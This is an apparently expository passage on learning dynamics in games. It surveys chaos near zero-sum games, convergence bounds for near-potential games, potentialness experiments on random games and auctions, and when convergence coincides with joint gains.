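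Hussain and colleagues cite several studies as evidence that learning can become chaotic after a slight departure from zero-sum. One of the best known concerns rock-paper-scissors with ties that slightly favour one player. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) reproduces its chaotic paths for a tie payoff of 0.25. But this game is still exactly zero-sum if one player gains from a tie what the other loses. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) finds chaos in simulations of ordinary rock-paper-scissors, which is also zero-sum, when three linked players play it, though not when only two do.

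Better evidence comes from games that are competitive without being zero-sum. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) cites experiments in which experience-weighted attraction, a model of how people learn, produced cycles and chaos in two-player games with negatively correlated payoffs. It also cites a proof that the multiplicative weights learning rule can be chaotic in a congestion game, where players share roads or other resources. Congestion games are potential games, which belong to the common-interest extreme, so neither that extreme nor the competitive one guarantees orderly learning.

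### Near-potential games

Simpler learning methods are more predictable near a potential game. Let δ be the distance from a game to the nearest potential game and h the number of outcomes. Candogan and colleagues show that players who take turns switching to better actions end up among outcomes where no player can gain more than δh by changing their own action.

To see why, suppose the players cycle through a loop of outcomes. The potential returns to its starting value after each lap, so its changes add up to zero. Each player's gain differs from the change in potential by at most δ, so the gains on a loop of at most h steps add up to at most δh. Every step is an improvement, so no single gain can exceed δh.

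For a 3×3 game at distance 0.01, the limit is 0.09. For a 100×100 game at the same distance, it is 100, which is useless if the payoffs are between 0 and 1. In a 2×2 game, the distance is |d_A − d_B|/4. In the example with θ = −0.01, the distance is about 1 and the limit is about 4, while the largest gain on the players' cycle is 2.

Candogan and colleagues prove similar results for two other methods. In logit response, players usually choose a best response but sometimes experiment. As the experiments become rarer, play concentrates on outcomes where the potential of the nearby game is near its maximum. Under fictitious play, the players' average behaviour ends up close to an equilibrium if the game has finitely many equilibria and is close enough to a potential game.

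Fictitious play thus works in games close to potential games as well as in zero-sum ones. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) warns that fictitious play may cycle in general games without even the average strategies converging. The paper also distinguishes methods whose latest strategy converges from those whose average does. In the second case, an engineer who keeps only a model's final checkpoint loses the average strategy, which is the one that converges.

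### Potentialness and convergence

Bichler and colleagues tested whether potentialness predicts convergence in games between these extremes. They generated a million random games for each combination of number of players and number of actions, drawing every payoff uniformly between 0 and 1. They sorted the games into 20 groups by potentialness and ran a form of multiplicative weights with slowly shrinking step sizes, starting from uniform play. They counted a run as converged if, within 2,000 iterations, every player's payoff was within a relative 10⁻⁸ of what a best response would have earned.

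Learning rarely converged in games with a potentialness below 0.4 and mostly converged in games above 0.6. The method can settle only at a strict pure equilibrium, where any player would do worse by changing only their own action. Games with low potentialness are less likely to have a pure equilibrium, but this isn't the only reason for the pattern, because the convergence rates cover only games with a strict one. Random starting points gave similar results. Games with nearly the same potentialness still differed a lot in how often learning converged.

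Because the criterion looks only at the latest strategies, matching pennies counts as a failure.

Bichler and colleagues also studied auctions and contests. Learning converged in first-price and second-price auctions and in Tullock contests, where a player's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. It did not converge in the all-pay auction, where the highest bidder wins but everyone pays their bid. The all-pay auction had the lowest potentialness of these games and has no pure equilibrium.

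They then mixed the potential and harmonic components of each game in different proportions and ran the method from 100 random starting points for each mixture. In every game, learning converged once potentialness rose above a threshold, and a strict pure equilibrium appeared at the same point. The threshold varied between games, so 0.4 and 0.6 are only rough guides for random tables.

Potentialness rose when bidders knew only their own valuation of the prize, and it increased with the number of possible valuations. With two or four possible valuations, the all-pay auction gained a pure equilibrium and learning converged to it. The bidders were still competing for one prize, so the change in learning does not show that their interests had become less opposed.

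More recent work suggests that the learning rule matters as much as the game. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) proves that a simple adaptive rule reaches a pure equilibrium in all but a vanishing fraction of random many-action games that have one. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) studies two network games whose players are linked differently. It proves that, within a very wide class of learning rules, any rule that is stable at one game's mixed equilibrium is unstable at the other's.

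### Convergence and joint gains

Since some zero-sum games are also potential games, knowing that a game is zero-sum doesn't tell us whether learning will settle, as Legacci and colleagues point out. Nor does settling tell us whether the players could gain together. The next table describes ordinary learning by multiplicative weights, with each player responding only to their own payoff. The last column compares the best joint play with equilibrium:

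| Game | Does learning settle? | Possible joint gain per player |
|---|---|---|
| Donation game, subtracting 2 | Yes, when both keep | 0 |
| Donation game | Yes, when both keep | 2 |
| Matching pennies | No | 0 |
| All-pay auction for a prize of 1 | No | about 0.5 |

The first two games differ only in nonstrategic terms, so players learn the same way in both and miss the joint gain in the second. In the all-pay auction with two equal bidders, the bids use up almost the whole prize in equilibrium. If both bid nothing and a coin toss decided the winner, each would get half the prize on average.

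Players can even do better by failing to converge. Candogan and colleagues describe a game that, after rescaling, is rock-paper-scissors with a draw bonus just below 1. Two players using fictitious play start with the same beliefs and break ties in the same way. Their average behaviour never approaches the equilibrium, because they play each action for longer and longer stretches. But their beliefs stay identical, so they choose the same action in every round, always draw, and each earn three times the equilibrium payoff.
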